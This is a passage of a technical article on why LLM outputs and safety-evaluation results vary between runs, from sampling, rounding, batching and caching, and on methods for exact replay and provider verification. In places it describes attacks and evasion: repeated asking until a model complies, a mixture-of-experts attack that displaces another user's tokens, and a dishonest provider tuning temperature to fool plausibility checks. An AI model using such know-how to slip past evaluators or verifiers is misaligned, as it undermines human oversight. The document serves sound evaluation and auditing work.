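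When Larsen kept only the responses on which both judges agreed, the share of requests that changed label fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Larsen warns against treating the difference as judge noise, because discarding disputed responses also discards borderline answers that the model gave.

### How far to trust a single run

According to Larsen, safety benchmarks typically run each request once, so Larsen checked how often the label from one run matches the majority label from all 20. For Llama 3.1 8B, with the larger Llama as the judge, a single run matched 92.5% of the time, the majority of three runs 95.1%, and the majority of ten 97.8%. When the temperature was fixed and the standard was the majority of five seeds, a single run matched 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.

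These percentages are somewhat inflated because the single run is itself counted in the majority. The majority is also a poor standard for rare failures. If a model refuses a harmful request in 18 of 20 runs, the majority label is refusal, and a single run that refuses counts as correct. But a person who wants the harmful answer can ask again. Larsen found at least one compliant response for 454 of the 3,504 combinations of request and model. For half of these, a user could expect to get a compliant response within about two attempts.

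The rates depend heavily on the mix of requests. Copyright requests made up an eighth of the set, and nearly all of them were unstable, compared with 22% of hacking requests and 20% of misinformation requests. The models complied with copyright requests 45.9% of the time, which suggests that their training did not settle whether reproducing protected text counts as harm. A test set with fewer copyright requests would probably give a lower overall rate of instability.

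Even these comparisons are approximate, because Larsen sorted the requests by keyword, and 292 of them matched no category. The models were also small, and Larsen gave them no system prompt, the standing instructions that companies usually put before a user's message. The 18 to 28% range is good evidence that single runs can mislead, but it should not be applied to a much larger commercial model.

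### Why temperature zero is no cure

Labels change least at temperature zero, and evaluating there makes sense if the deployed system also runs at temperature zero. Larsen recommends low temperatures for safety-critical uses. If the deployed system samples, an evaluation at temperature zero does not measure how it behaves in deployment.

Suppose that a model's first token decides whether it refuses. At T = 1, token A, which begins a refusal, has a probability of 0.67, and token B, which begins a harmful answer, has a probability of 0.24. At temperature zero the model always picks A, so an evaluator sees only refusals, however many times they repeat the test. In a product that runs at T = 1, about one user in four gets the harmful answer.

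Testing at temperature zero can also overstate how often a model complies. For example, a model might open with "Sure" with probability 0.40 and then comply, or open with "I" (0.35) or "Sorry" (0.25) and then refuse. Under greedy decoding it always complies, while under sampling it refuses 60% of the time. Larsen reports the lowest compliance rate at temperature 1, perhaps because the models then wrote less coherent, unhelpful answers. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a result at temperature zero is a worst case or a best case.

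Larsen's figure of 98.7% compares runs at temperature zero only with each other, so it does not show how well they predict the model's behaviour at temperature 1. To learn that, an evaluator has to run each request several times at the deployed settings. Evaluators of GPT-6 Astra have no other choice, but they at least test the model under the sampling settings that its users get.

Temperature zero does not deliver full repeatability either. Even there, Qwen 2.5's wording usually changed from run to run.

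## Why outputs differ even at temperature zero

At temperature zero the decoder always takes the token with the highest logit, so two runs of the same prompt can diverge only if the model computed different logits. These differences are usually tiny and originate in how computers store numbers.

### The order of addition

A floating-point number has a fixed number of digits and an exponent that sets where the decimal point goes. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) illustrates the resulting rounding error with numbers that keep three significant digits. Adding 23.4 to 1230 should give 1253.4, but three digits can only hold 1250, so part of the smaller number is lost.

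The amount lost to rounding depends on the order of the additions. Ordinary software gives 0 for (0.1 + 10<sup>20</sup>) − 10<sup>20</sup>, because rounding drops the 0.1 when it is added to 10<sup>20</sup>. It gives 0.1 for 0.1 + (10<sup>20</sup> − 10<sup>20</sup>), because the large numbers cancel first. Thinking Machines Lab summed four numbers and their negatives, which should total zero, in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

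Those examples use 64-bit numbers. Language models use much coarser formats to save memory and time, most often one called BF16.

| Format | Bits for the digits | Gap between neighbouring numbers from 8 to 16 |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 23 | 0.00000095 |
| FP16 | 10 | 0.0078 |
| BF16 | 7 | 0.0625 |

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the order of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 changes the total in BF16. The next number above 1 that BF16 can hold is 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Starting with 1 + 0.0016 gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 rounds down to 1 again. In FP32, both orders give the same total.

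### How other people's requests change the order

Running a language model mostly involves multiplying matrices, and each output number is the sum of many products. Adding up these products is called a reduction. The kernel, the routine that performs the operation, has to divide the work among the GPU's many cores.

When many requests arrive together, each core can compute complete sums on its own. When there are few, the kernel may split a single sum across cores that would otherwise sit idle. For a list of 1,000 products, four cores might each add 250, and the kernel then combines the four subtotals. Because the additions are rounded, splitting the sum can change its last digits.

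A server groups requests that arrive at about the same time into a batch, so the batch size depends on how busy the server is. One person's output can therefore depend on other people's traffic, even though no information passes between their requests. A system is batch-invariant if a request's output doesn't depend on the rest of its batch.

Thinking Machines Lab wrote a short program that multiplies the first row of a 2,048-row matrix by another matrix, then multiplies all 2,048 rows and takes the first row of the result. The two answers should be identical, but they differed by up to 1,669. The products in this test largely cancel each other, which magnifies rounding errors. The errors inside a real model are probably much smaller.

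Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran the same texts through a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, in FP16, both alone and in batches of 32. The highest-scoring next token changed at 62 of 32,640 positions, or 0.19%.

### Why only near ties matter

Taking the highest-scoring token discards errors completely if they are smaller than the gap between the top two logits. All 62 changes occurred where that gap was below 0.05, which was true of only 4.3% of positions.

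Yuan and colleagues show a near tie in two real runs. In the first, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, so it wrote "know". In the second, under different conditions, "have" got 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the model wrote "have", and the answers diverged from there. The first pair of probabilities corresponds to a logit gap of 0.125, which is the spacing between neighbouring BF16 numbers from 16 to 32. The two logits were probably one BF16 step apart in the first run and equal in the second.

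In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) gave ten exam questions to four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, batching each question with 1, 3, 7 or 15 other randomly selected questions. They ran every setup 50 times in BF16 on three kinds of Nvidia GPU and one Huawei chip, and compared the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens at each step until the runs diverged.

About 90% of the probabilities varied by less than 0.01% over the 50 runs, and about 1% varied by as much as 5%. Almost all the large variations were in tokens with probabilities between roughly 0.1 and 0.9. The logits varied about equally everywhere, so the difference comes from softmax. With two candidate tokens, changing the gap between their logits by a small amount d changes the probability p by about p(1 − p)d. If d is 0.1, a probability of 0.50 moves by 2.5 percentage points, but a probability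 of 0.99 moves by only 0.1 points.

The variations were similar on all four chips and in versions of Google's Gemma 3 from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. Fu and colleagues conclude that models differ more in how often their top choices for the next token are nearly tied, and in how long their answers are, than in how much their arithmetic varies. If so, an evaluator could estimate how fragile an answer is from a single run by counting its near ties.

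Rounding can also change the result of seeded sampling. If it slightly shifts the boundary between two tokens' probability intervals, a random draw close to that boundary can pick the other token.

### Random threads or changing batches

Many engineers instead attributed the variation to the order in which GPU threads finish. A GPU runs many threads at once, and if each adds its number to a shared total as soon as it finishes, the order of addition can change on every run. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a blog post about the article of the same name, Willison (2025) recalls having believed this explanation, like many others. Yuan and colleagues also attribute the order to thread scheduling.

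Thinking Machines Lab agrees that rounding is the underlying problem but disputes the thread explanation. Threads can add to a shared total in whatever order they finish, using an operation called an atomic add, but running a language model normally involves none. The kernels keep each sum on one core or combine the subtotals in a fixed order. The team multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got the same bits every time. One common training operation does use atomic adds, so the thread explanation can still apply to training.

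One possible explanation is that a server's arithmetic repeats exactly for a fixed batch of requests, and outputs vary mainly because the batch size changes with the load. If so, the same would happen on CPUs or Google's TPUs.

Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per answer. The model produced 80 different texts. The most common one appeared 78 times, so two answers picked at random would match less than 8% of the time.

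All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, which ended with Feynman's date of birth and the word "in". At token 103, 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City", both of which are correct. Near ties between candidate tokens later in the text split the answers further. With kernels that always add numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers matched, though the model ran more slowly.

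This result shows that the order of addition caused the variation. By itself it does not rule out threads as the source, because kernels with a fixed order would remove variation from threads too. Experiments that repeat exactly the same computation give better evidence. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty ran every text alone twice before putting it in a batch, and the repeat never changed a token in any valid run. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) describes tests in which three models of 7 to 14 billion parameters processed one request at a time. When no earlier work was reused, second runs reproduced all 277,280 tokens and their probabilities.

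Fu and colleagues attribute the variation to the order of operations on a busy GPU, but their results fit either explanation because their batches contained random questions. Questions of different lengths can change the shape of a batch even when the number of requests stays the same. The evidence favours Thinking Machines Lab's explanation, although the exact repeats come from fairly small models on single GPUs.

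If threads caused the variation, outputs would vary even from a model running alone on the evaluator's own machine, but if batches cause it, the evaluator can get exact repeats by processing the same requests in the same groups. Users of a commercial service can't do this because they don't control which requests share their batch. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that in thousands of completions from OpenAI's service with fixed seeds, differences were rare and concentrated at a small number of token positions, as one would expect from near ties.

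### Why one test of batching can mislead

The studies disagree about whether larger batches cause more variation. Fu and colleagues found that they do, while Yuan and colleagues found more variation with smaller batches. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found almost no effect. The typical size of the error changed by only 3% between batches of 2 and 64, and batches of 16, 32 and 64 gave identical statistics. This suggests that the kernel switched between a few fixed ways of adding, so the error did not grow steadily with batch size.

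The effect of batching can disappear at some batch sizes and text lengths. In one test with 384-token texts, batches of 8 changed the gap between the top two logits at 53.5% of positions, and batches of 32 changed it at none. With 512-token texts, no batch size changed anything, so a team that tested only that length would wrongly conclude that its system was batch-invariant. The same operations gave bit-identical results on an Apple GPU, so the problem comes from how engineers write kernels and could be avoided.

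In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) ran one prompt through Qwen3-8B, both alone and in four different batches. The answer changed only in the batch of eight identical prompts, at token 58. When Verma repeated the comparison five times, the answer never changed. Demonstrations like this show that batching can change a text, but they give little evidence of how often it does.

### Number format and hardware

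More precise number formats remove most of the variation. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty compared the three formats on one GPU, again with 32,640 positions and a batch of 32. The top token changed at 320 positions in BF16, 45 in FP16 and none in FP32. The smallest error they observed was exactly 8 times as large in BF16 as in FP16, as expected given that BF16 has three fewer bits of precision.

Yuan and colleagues measured how this affects test scores. They ran four models at temperature zero in 12 setups, combining two types of Nvidia GPU (L40S and A100), two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. Two of the models were reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 setups, in percentage points, on two sets of competition mathematics problems.

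| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | FP16 | FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

The 9.15-point variation on AIME'24 amounts to fewer than three answers, because the benchmark has only 30 problems. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the same model varied by about one point.

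The reasoning model's wording varied much more. In BF16, its text differed between setups for more than 90% of the MATH500 problems, compared with 2.2% in FP32. On AIME'24, the length of its answers to the same problem had an average standard deviation of 9,190 tokens, compared with 211 for Qwen2.5-7B. Yuan and colleagues found that the most likely next tokens are often nearly tied in reasoning models. These models also write much longer answers, so a small difference has more chances to change the text.

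Four GPUs generally gave more variation than two, and A100s slightly more than L40S chips. FP32 nearly eliminated the variation, but it doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16.

Yuan and colleagues also averaged scores over 16 or 64 runs sampled at a temperature of 0.7. The averages still differed between setups, which they attribute largely to limited precision. This explanation seems doubtful. With 16 runs on 30 problems, chance alone can produce a standard deviation of up to 2.3 points in the averages, and the largest they observed was 1.9. With 64 runs, the first model in the table varied more in FP32 than in BF16. These results therefore do not show that rounding adds much to the randomness of sampling.

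### Software versions

Thinking Machines Lab warns that the same program may give a different value on another GPU or another version of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. But *Same Request, Different Answer* reports that when its tests moved to another machine with the same type of GPU and a newer driver, the check runs matched the earlier ones in every token and probability.

Replacing a component of the software can have a much larger effect. When Verma switched between two implementations of attention, the operation by which each token draws on earlier ones, 55% of Qwen3-8B's answers to 256 grade-school mathematics problems changed. Reruns with the same implementation changed fewer than 1%. The switch also changed 39% of answers from a Meta model and 43% from a Mistral model.

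Verma also cites *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026), which compared engines, the programs that load and run a model. Across five engines, one reasoning model's score on the same kind of problems varied by 16.6 percentage points, and the success rate of jailbreak attacks on identical weights varied by 8.9 points. These figures overstate the effect of rounding because some of the variation came from different default settings, which an evaluator can correct.

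### Reused work from earlier requests

Before a model writes anything, it processes the whole prompt and stores intermediate results, called keys and values, for each token. Many servers use a technique called prefix caching, which reuses these results when a later request starts with the same text.

Reusing stored results can change the order of addition. Suppose an attention kernel adds in blocks of 32 tokens and the text has 128 tokens. Processing the whole text at once takes four blocks. If the server has already stored results for the first 80 tokens, some kernels handle those separately, using three blocks for the stored tokens and two for the remaining 48. The subtotals then contain different numbers.

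*Same Request, Different Answer* isolates the effect of prefix caching by processing one request at a time at temperature zero. In 80 multi-step tasks, turning on caching changed what the model did in 36% to 91% of tasks, depending on the model, the engine and the number format. For Qwen2.5-7B, caching changed 37% of tasks with 16-bit weights and 83% with weights compressed to about four bits.

Compression might have this effect by changing the model or by changing the arithmetic. To find out which, the researchers converted the four-bit weights back to 16-bit numbers and ran them through the 16-bit kernels. The share fell to 33%, so most of the increase came from the kernels for compressed weights.

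The cached runs weren't random either, since their outputs repeated exactly when the researchers restored the cache to the same state before each run. But a request doesn't specify the state of the cache, and servers don't normally reset it between tests. Repeating the 80 tasks on a freshly started server with the vLLM engine changed none of the outputs. In three sessions where both passes used the same running server, the outputs changed for 7, 8 and 22 tasks. An evaluator who controls the server can avoid this variation by restarting the server before each run or by turning the cache off.

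*The Illusion of Equivalence* (2026) describes a similar comparison for the cache that a model uses within a single answer. Cached and uncached FP16 runs still differed at temperature zero and under two kinds of sampling with shared random draws.

The cache does not explain every difference, though. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) examines 59 mathematics prompts on which a small model gave different answers in BF16 and FP16. Giving the FP16 model the cache from the BF16 run changed its token to the BF16 run's token in 36% of cases and left it unchanged in the rest.

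### Models that route tokens to experts

Many large models use a mixture of experts, in which a router scores a set of sub-networks, called experts, for each token and sends the token only to the few with the highest scores. When experts' scores are nearly tied, the router can choose a different expert from one run to the next, just as a near tie between tokens can produce a different token. A different expert performs a different calculation.

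Some designs also limit how many tokens each expert accepts from a batch. *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (2024) shows that an attacker could fill an expert with their own tokens, so that another user's tokens have to go elsewhere. The simplest scheme assigns experts in order of position in the batch, so the last request is the most exposed. In a test that always put the target request first, the attack caused no error. Higher precision wouldn't prevent the attack, because the attack doesn't depend on rounding.

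None of these studies measured how much routing adds to variation in ordinary use. Verma counted the different answers each model gave to the same prompt across five kinds of batch. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a mixture-of-experts model, averaged 3.8. A mixture-of-experts model from Alibaba gave two, but so did an Alibaba model without a mixture of experts, and a smaller model without one gave a single answer. These models differ in many other ways, and Verma did not record which experts they used. The model in the Feynman experiment also uses a mixture of experts, and all its answers matched once the kernels were batch-invariant, so at least in that setup routing was not a separate source of variation.

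### How often the final answer changes

Most changes in wording do not change the answer. Verma tested this by running three models on 1,000 grade-school mathematics problems each, with and without prefix caching. *Same Request, Different Answer* reports a similar test with 500 problems. The figures are percentages of all problems, except in the last column, which gives percentage points.

| Model | Text changed | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Net change in accuracy |
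|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (Verma) | 46.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 | −0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (Verma) | 43.3 | 2.0 | 2.9 | +0.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B (Verma) | 33.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, four-bit (*Same Request, Different Answer*) | 45.4 | 0.6 | 1.8 | +1.2 |

Between a third and a half of the texts changed, but only 2% to 5% of the answers went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. That is between one in 19 and one in 9 of the changed texts. These changes mostly cancelled out, and neither study found a consistent gain or loss in accuracy.

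Changes in individual answers between runs cancel out more fully in large tests. If three answers in a 30-problem test happen to change in the same direction, the score moves by 10 points, which helps explain why Yuan and colleagues found such large swings on AIME'24. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites work by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy moved by double-digit percentages between repeated runs at temperature zero, so the changes do not always average out to a small effect.

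Verma ran these paired tests only for prefix caching on school mathematics, not for changes in batch size. In the one comparison of attention software, Qwen3-8B scored 90.2% with one implementation and 92.6% with the other. The difference is six problems out of 256, too few to show which is better.

Refusals may be less stable than mathematical answers, judging by the label changes Larsen found at temperature zero. However, Larsen compared five runs instead of two, and the judge added some noise. An average refusal rate could stay almost the same while the model refused different requests each time. This matters little for a claim about the average, but a single change from refusal to compliance would disprove a claim that the model never answers a particular dangerous question.

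Verma recommends deciding which kind of agreement a test needs before running it. Tracing a bug or auditing a particular answer requires identical tokens. For a product change, it may be enough for scores on the same tasks to stay within a limit set in advance. For a research claim, it may be enough for averages over repeated runs to agree within a stated margin.

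## Replaying a model run exactly, or checking it within a tolerance

At temperature zero, outputs vary mainly because the rounding in one request depends on which other requests share its batch. Thinking Machines Lab gave this explanation in September 2025, and several teams have since built serving software that removes the dependence. An evaluator who runs a model on such software can repeat a test and compare the two outputs bit by bit. If the model runs on someone else's server or on different hardware, the evaluator can't expect an exact match but can still check whether the output is close enough to what the model should have produced.

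### Fixing the order of addition

Only operations that add up lists of numbers can round differently when the order changes. Thinking Machines Lab identified three such operations in a language model: matrix multiplication, attention, and a normalisation step that rescales each token's internal values. For each, it wrote a batch-invariant kernel, which adds a request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size.

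A GPU multiplies matrices in rectangular tiles. Standard libraries switch to smaller tiles when the batch is small, because a large tile would be mostly empty, and this can change the order in which the products are added. Thinking Machines Lab compiled one kernel configuration, used it for every batch size, and reported a speed loss of about 20%. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, found that the same kernel's peak speed on their own GPU was 63% lower than the standard kernel's.

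Attention is harder to make reproducible because one sum can run over thousands of earlier tokens, and kernels usually split that sum among the GPU's cores. A standard kernel divides the tokens evenly into a number of pieces that depends on the batch, so 1,000 earlier tokens might form four pieces of 250 in one batch and two of 500 in another.

The batch-invariant kernel fixes the size of the pieces instead of their number. With a size of 256, the 1,000 tokens always divide into 256, 256, 256 and 232, however busy the server is. The team also made the server merge stored results from earlier work with the new ones before the sum starts, so reusing a cache doesn't change the boundaries.

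To measure the slowdown, the team had Qwen3-8B generate 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each on one GPU. The vLLM engine took 26 seconds with its standard kernels, 55 seconds with the first version of the batch-invariant kernels, and 42 seconds after the team improved the attention kernel. The team had not put much effort into making the new kernels fast.

SGLang, another widely used engine, gained a deterministic mode later that month. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports that, in a test with 50 trials, the standard mode gave up to 18 different outputs and the deterministic mode gave one. The deterministic mode took 24% to 46% longer with two of the engine's three attention kernels and 45% to 55% longer with the third. LMSYS recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducing results. At that time it worked only for models without a mixture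 of experts, and only on one or two GPUs.

### Fixing the shape of the batch

Batch-invariant kernels slow down every request in the batch, including those that don't need exact repetition. Gond and colleagues ran a server with 11 requests, only one of which had to be repeatable. The server produced 931 tokens per second with standard kernels and 415 with SGLang's deterministic mode.

Their own system, LLM-42, keeps the standard kernels. Most of these add numbers in the same order whenever the batch has the same shape, and a request's place in the batch makes no difference. For each request that must be repeatable, the server works as follows:

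1. It processes the prompt without mixing it with other people's prompts.
2. It writes the next tokens, say 64 of them, with the standard kernels and whatever other requests happen to be in the batch.
3. It runs those tokens through the model again in a checking pass that always has the same shape, and finds the token that this pass would choose at each position.
4. If all the tokens agree, it sends them to the user. Otherwise it keeps the tokens before the first disagreement, takes the checking pass's choice at that point, and throws away the rest.
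5. It replaces the stored results for those tokens with the ones from the checking pass and returns to step 2.

The checking pass is fast because a model can process many existing tokens at once but has to generate new ones one at a time. Disagreements are also rare. In the worst of eight workloads, with every request marked as repeatable, the server had to regenerate 11% of its tokens. In the 11-request test, the server produced 911 tokens per second.

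*CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) avoids a checking pass by keeping the batch shape constant. The system processes each prompt alone, then always generates tokens in batches of 256 slots, filling any empty slots with dummy tokens. On three large models, it produced 15% to 324% more tokens per second than vLLM's batch-invariant mode. With only one request running, however, most of the computation goes to dummy tokens, and CoRun was slower than the batch-invariant mode when the batch had more than 64 slots.

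Zhao and colleagues prove their guarantee by assuming that the standard kernels' results don't depend on a request's position in the batch. They tested the guarantee directly on only 32 prompts per model, with at most eight output tokens each. Most texts diverge much later than the eighth token, so the test is weaker evidence for the guarantee than the proof.

*BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) keeps a smaller batch shape constant. Every batch contains the same number of requests, such as four, and the server pads every prompt to a standard width, so the shape doesn't depend on which other requests share a batch with the protected one. In single-GPU tests, pairs of runs that differed only in those other requests produced identical texts 52.59% of the time with ordinary batching and 100% of the time with BlockLock. The guarantee doesn't hold if the batch size changes, and the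 tests covered only models without a mixture of experts.

Qi and colleagues also report that their version of CoRun took more than three times as long as ordinary batching. But they ran it with four requests in a batch of 256 places, the light load that Zhao's team had already warned about.

A side result from the same study qualifies Thinking Machines Lab's claim that the arithmetic always repeats exactly for a fixed batch. On Nvidia's H100, the default attention kernel gave different texts when the same request was run alone repeatedly. In one case a logit moved from 24.625 to 24.5, one step in BF16 at that size, and two tokens changed places. The repeats matched once the team turned that kernel off. Qi and colleagues did not establish why it varied. An evaluator who relies on exact replay should therefore first check that a request repeats when it runs alone.

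### Keeping the fast kernels

Batch-invariant kernels are not enough for exact replay if the engine still chooses kernels based on the batch. For example, it may pick a different tile width for a larger batch, or a different way to combine subtotals across GPUs when there is more data to send. The deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang avoid this by allowing only one conservative kernel for each operation, which is often much slower than the fastest one.

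Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *DETENT*, instead trace how the engine chooses a kernel. Their software finds the smallest set of values it can replace with constants so that the batch no longer affects the choice. On the two main test models, these sets contained six and nine values. The software then tries the permitted constants on traffic similar to what the operator expects and keeps the fastest.

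With Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B on four GPUs, Detent took 1.04 to 1.17 times the standard time per token, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the engines' deterministic modes. The largest gaps come from overloaded servers, where requests pile up behind a slow mode. When the team scaled the load to what each system could handle, the deterministic modes still took 2.0 to 2.3 times as long as Detent in the two reported cases. Detent's speed also depends on good tuning, and one workload took 4.17 times as long with constants chosen for a different kind of traffic.

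Each team reported the figures below for its own system. The models, GPUs and workloads differ, so the figures give only a rough ranking.

| System | What stays fixed | Slowdown against standard serving | Measured with |
|---|---|---|---|
| First prototype, on vLLM | Order of addition in every kernel | 62% to 112% | Qwen3-8B, one GPU |
| SGLang's deterministic mode, September 2025 | Order of addition in every kernel | 34% on average | Qwen3-8B, one GPU |
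| LLM-42 | Shape of the checking pass | 2% | Llama 3.1 8B, one request in 11 repeatable |
| CoRun | Shape of every batch | 68% | One writing step, 32 requests |
| BlockLock | Batch size and prompt width | 5% to 7% | Qwen3 8B and 14B, four requests |
| Detent | Choice of kernel | 4% to 17% | 30B and 70B models, four GPUs |

Xin and colleagues also ran standard SGLang, without any of these methods, on 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems at temperature zero. They changed only the number of requests running at a time, from 8 to 64 to all of them at once. Qwen3's text differed between loads on 790 problems and its final answer on 33. Llama's text differed on 484 and its answer on 16. Accuracy hardly changed, with Qwen3 scoring 93.7% at the lightest load and 94.0% at the heaviest.

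SGLang's deterministic mode gave the same text at all three loads. Detent gave the same text at the two heavier loads. The team had tuned Detent with different constants for the lightest load, which changes the order of addition and can therefore change the text.

Companies also have a reason to want exact repetition for training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, receives scores for them, and adjusts its weights. The training software recomputes the probabilities of the tokens the model has written, and if it rounds differently from the server that generated them, training can go wrong. In one of Xin's tests with standard kernels, the model's average reward fell from 0.733 to 0.436 within about 200 training steps. When the server and the training software used identical arithmetic, it rose to 0.843. If developers adopt identical arithmetic for training, evaluators could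 get exact replay almost as a by-product.

### What has to stay the same

All of these guarantees hold only while the system doesn't change. Zhao and colleagues' proof assumes the same weights, sampling settings, hardware and software, and the same division of the model among GPUs. It does not cover a new GPU generation, kernel version or number format, any of which can alter the arithmetic. Detent's guarantee also depends on its tuned constants, so if an operator retunes it for new traffic, earlier outputs may no longer replay.

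Exact replay has further requirements when the sampling temperature is above zero. SGLang's deterministic mode lets each request have its own seed, but Xin and colleagues found that the seeded answers changed in all 20 tests in which another request in the batch used top-p or temperature zero. The answers stayed the same when every request used plain temperature sampling. A setting in another user's request could therefore break a replay even in deterministic mode.

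An evaluator who wants a run to be replayable a year later therefore has to keep a good deal more than the prompt and the answer:

- the model's weights and the file that maps text to tokens
- the engine and driver versions, the GPU type and the number of GPUs
- the number format, and every setting that affects the choice of kernel or the shape of the batch
- the complete input, including any system prompt, with the sampling settings and the seed
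- the output tokens, preferably with their probabilities

For an agent, the record must also include everything its tools returned. A developer that retires a model and keeps only the transcript cannot replay the run.

### When someone else runs the model

Users of a commercial service can't meet these conditions, because the provider owns the machines. They often can't even be sure which system they are testing. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples. Several providers offer Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. When Moonshot compared how the model called tools at different providers, some reached only 61% to 72% similarity with Moonshot's reference version. The other example is a bug in Anthropic's own service that kept the most likely tokens from being chosen and went undetected for weeks. Claude sometimes inserted Thai or Chinese characters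 into answers to English prompts, or wrote code with obvious syntax errors.

Suppose an evaluation finds that a model refuses 95% of harmful requests in March, but only 90% when the evaluation is repeated in April. The drop could be due to chance, a fault in the service, a more heavily compressed copy of the model, or a new version under the old name. The two percentages are not enough to tell which. OpenAI's system fingerprint, now deprecated, would have ruled out some of these explanations.

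Requiring an exact match would not help here, because an honest provider with a different type of GPU would fail, and the evaluator could not distinguish it from a provider that had swapped the model. For this reason, Karvonen and colleagues expect checkers to keep needing a tolerance, even though batch-invariant kernels exist.

### Scoring each token against a trusted copy

Their method, DiFR, relies on how most engines sample. These engines draw a random number for every token in the vocabulary, multiply it by the temperature, add it to the token's logit, and take the token with the highest total. The seed fixes all the random numbers. This procedure gives the same probabilities as the one described in Section 3, in which a random number picks a segment of a line.

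The check then runs as follows:

1. The provider writes an answer using an agreed seed and agreed settings.
2. The verifier feeds the prompt and the complete answer into a trusted copy of the model. One pass gives the logits at every position, and it is typically three to five times as efficient as writing the answer would be.
3. At each position the verifier adds the random numbers that follow from the seed. The token with the highest total is the one that the trusted copy would have chosen.
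4. If the provider's token is the same, the score for that position is 0. If it differs, the score is the gap between the two totals, up to a maximum.
5. The verifier averages the scores over many tokens and compares the average with those from honest runs on hardware and software that it accepts.

For example, suppose tokens A, B and C have logits of 2, 1 and 0, the temperature is 1, and the random numbers are 0.10, 1.05 and 0.30. The totals are 2.10, 2.05 and 0.30, so the trusted copy picks A. If the provider reports B, the score is 0.05, a gap that a small rounding difference could explain. If it reports C, the score is 1.80, which rounding could not plausibly explain.

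The verifier uses the provider's text as the context at every position, so one different token doesn't invalidate the rest of the comparison. In an exact rerun, the texts usually diverge after the first difference, so the evaluator learns very little from the later tokens.

Honest providers and verifiers agreed on more than 98% of tokens. To test the method, Karvonen and colleagues changed the provider's setup. One change compressed (quantized) the model's weights from 16 bits to 4, which saves memory but degrades the model. They measured detection by AUC, which is 1 when a method separates two groups perfectly and 0.5 when it only guesses. The AUC for the 4-bit model was above 0.999 with 300 output tokens. A subtler change, which stored the model's intermediate results in 8 bits, took roughly 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. Small faults take many tokens to detect because a slightly faulty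 model still picks the expected token more than 95% of the time.

Detection was weaker for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, when the honest runs came from a mix of GPU types. Averaged scores could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 in place of 1.0, or a bug that chose at random between the top two tokens 1% of the time. When the verifier used the same hardware and software as the provider, it could detect both with a few thousand tokens.

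The verifier also has to decide which setups count as honest. For the same model, the Hugging Face library, a standard way to run open models, diverged from the reference about as much as the 8-bit storage did, even without tampering. Karvonen and colleagues left it out of their main baseline and say that users must judge such differences for themselves. If they had included it, the tolerance would have been wide enough to hide some real faults. A "within tolerance" result therefore means little unless the verifier says which setups it treated as acceptable.

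The shared seed makes the method hard to cheat. Without it, a verifier can only measure how plausible each token is under the trusted model. A provider with a compressed model can then adjust the temperature until the average plausibility looks right, which reduced detection almost to chance in the tests. With a known seed, there is usually just one correct token at each position, and DiFR kept working under the same attack.

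A second version of DiFR detects 4-bit compression from two tokens. The provider sends a short numerical fingerprint of the model's internal values along with the answer, and the verifier compares it with a fingerprint it computes itself. This requires changes to the provider's software, and the fingerprint can't show that the provider sampled the text honestly, because a provider could run any text through the right model and send a valid fingerprint.

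Both versions require the verifier to have the weights, which anyone can get for an open model. At temperature zero, generation uses no random numbers, so the verifier and the provider do not need to agree on a seed. Karvonen and colleagues used this to spot-check companies that serve Llama 3.1 8B. For a closed model, only the developer or an institute to which it has given the weights could run these checks.

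### Auditing a model whose weights are secret

GIMPS can check a primality result from a proof file with a fraction of the computation a rerun would take. Cryptographers can produce a similar proof for a language model, but doing so takes an extremely large amount of computation. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needs about 2,646 seconds (44 minutes) to prove one token from the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2.

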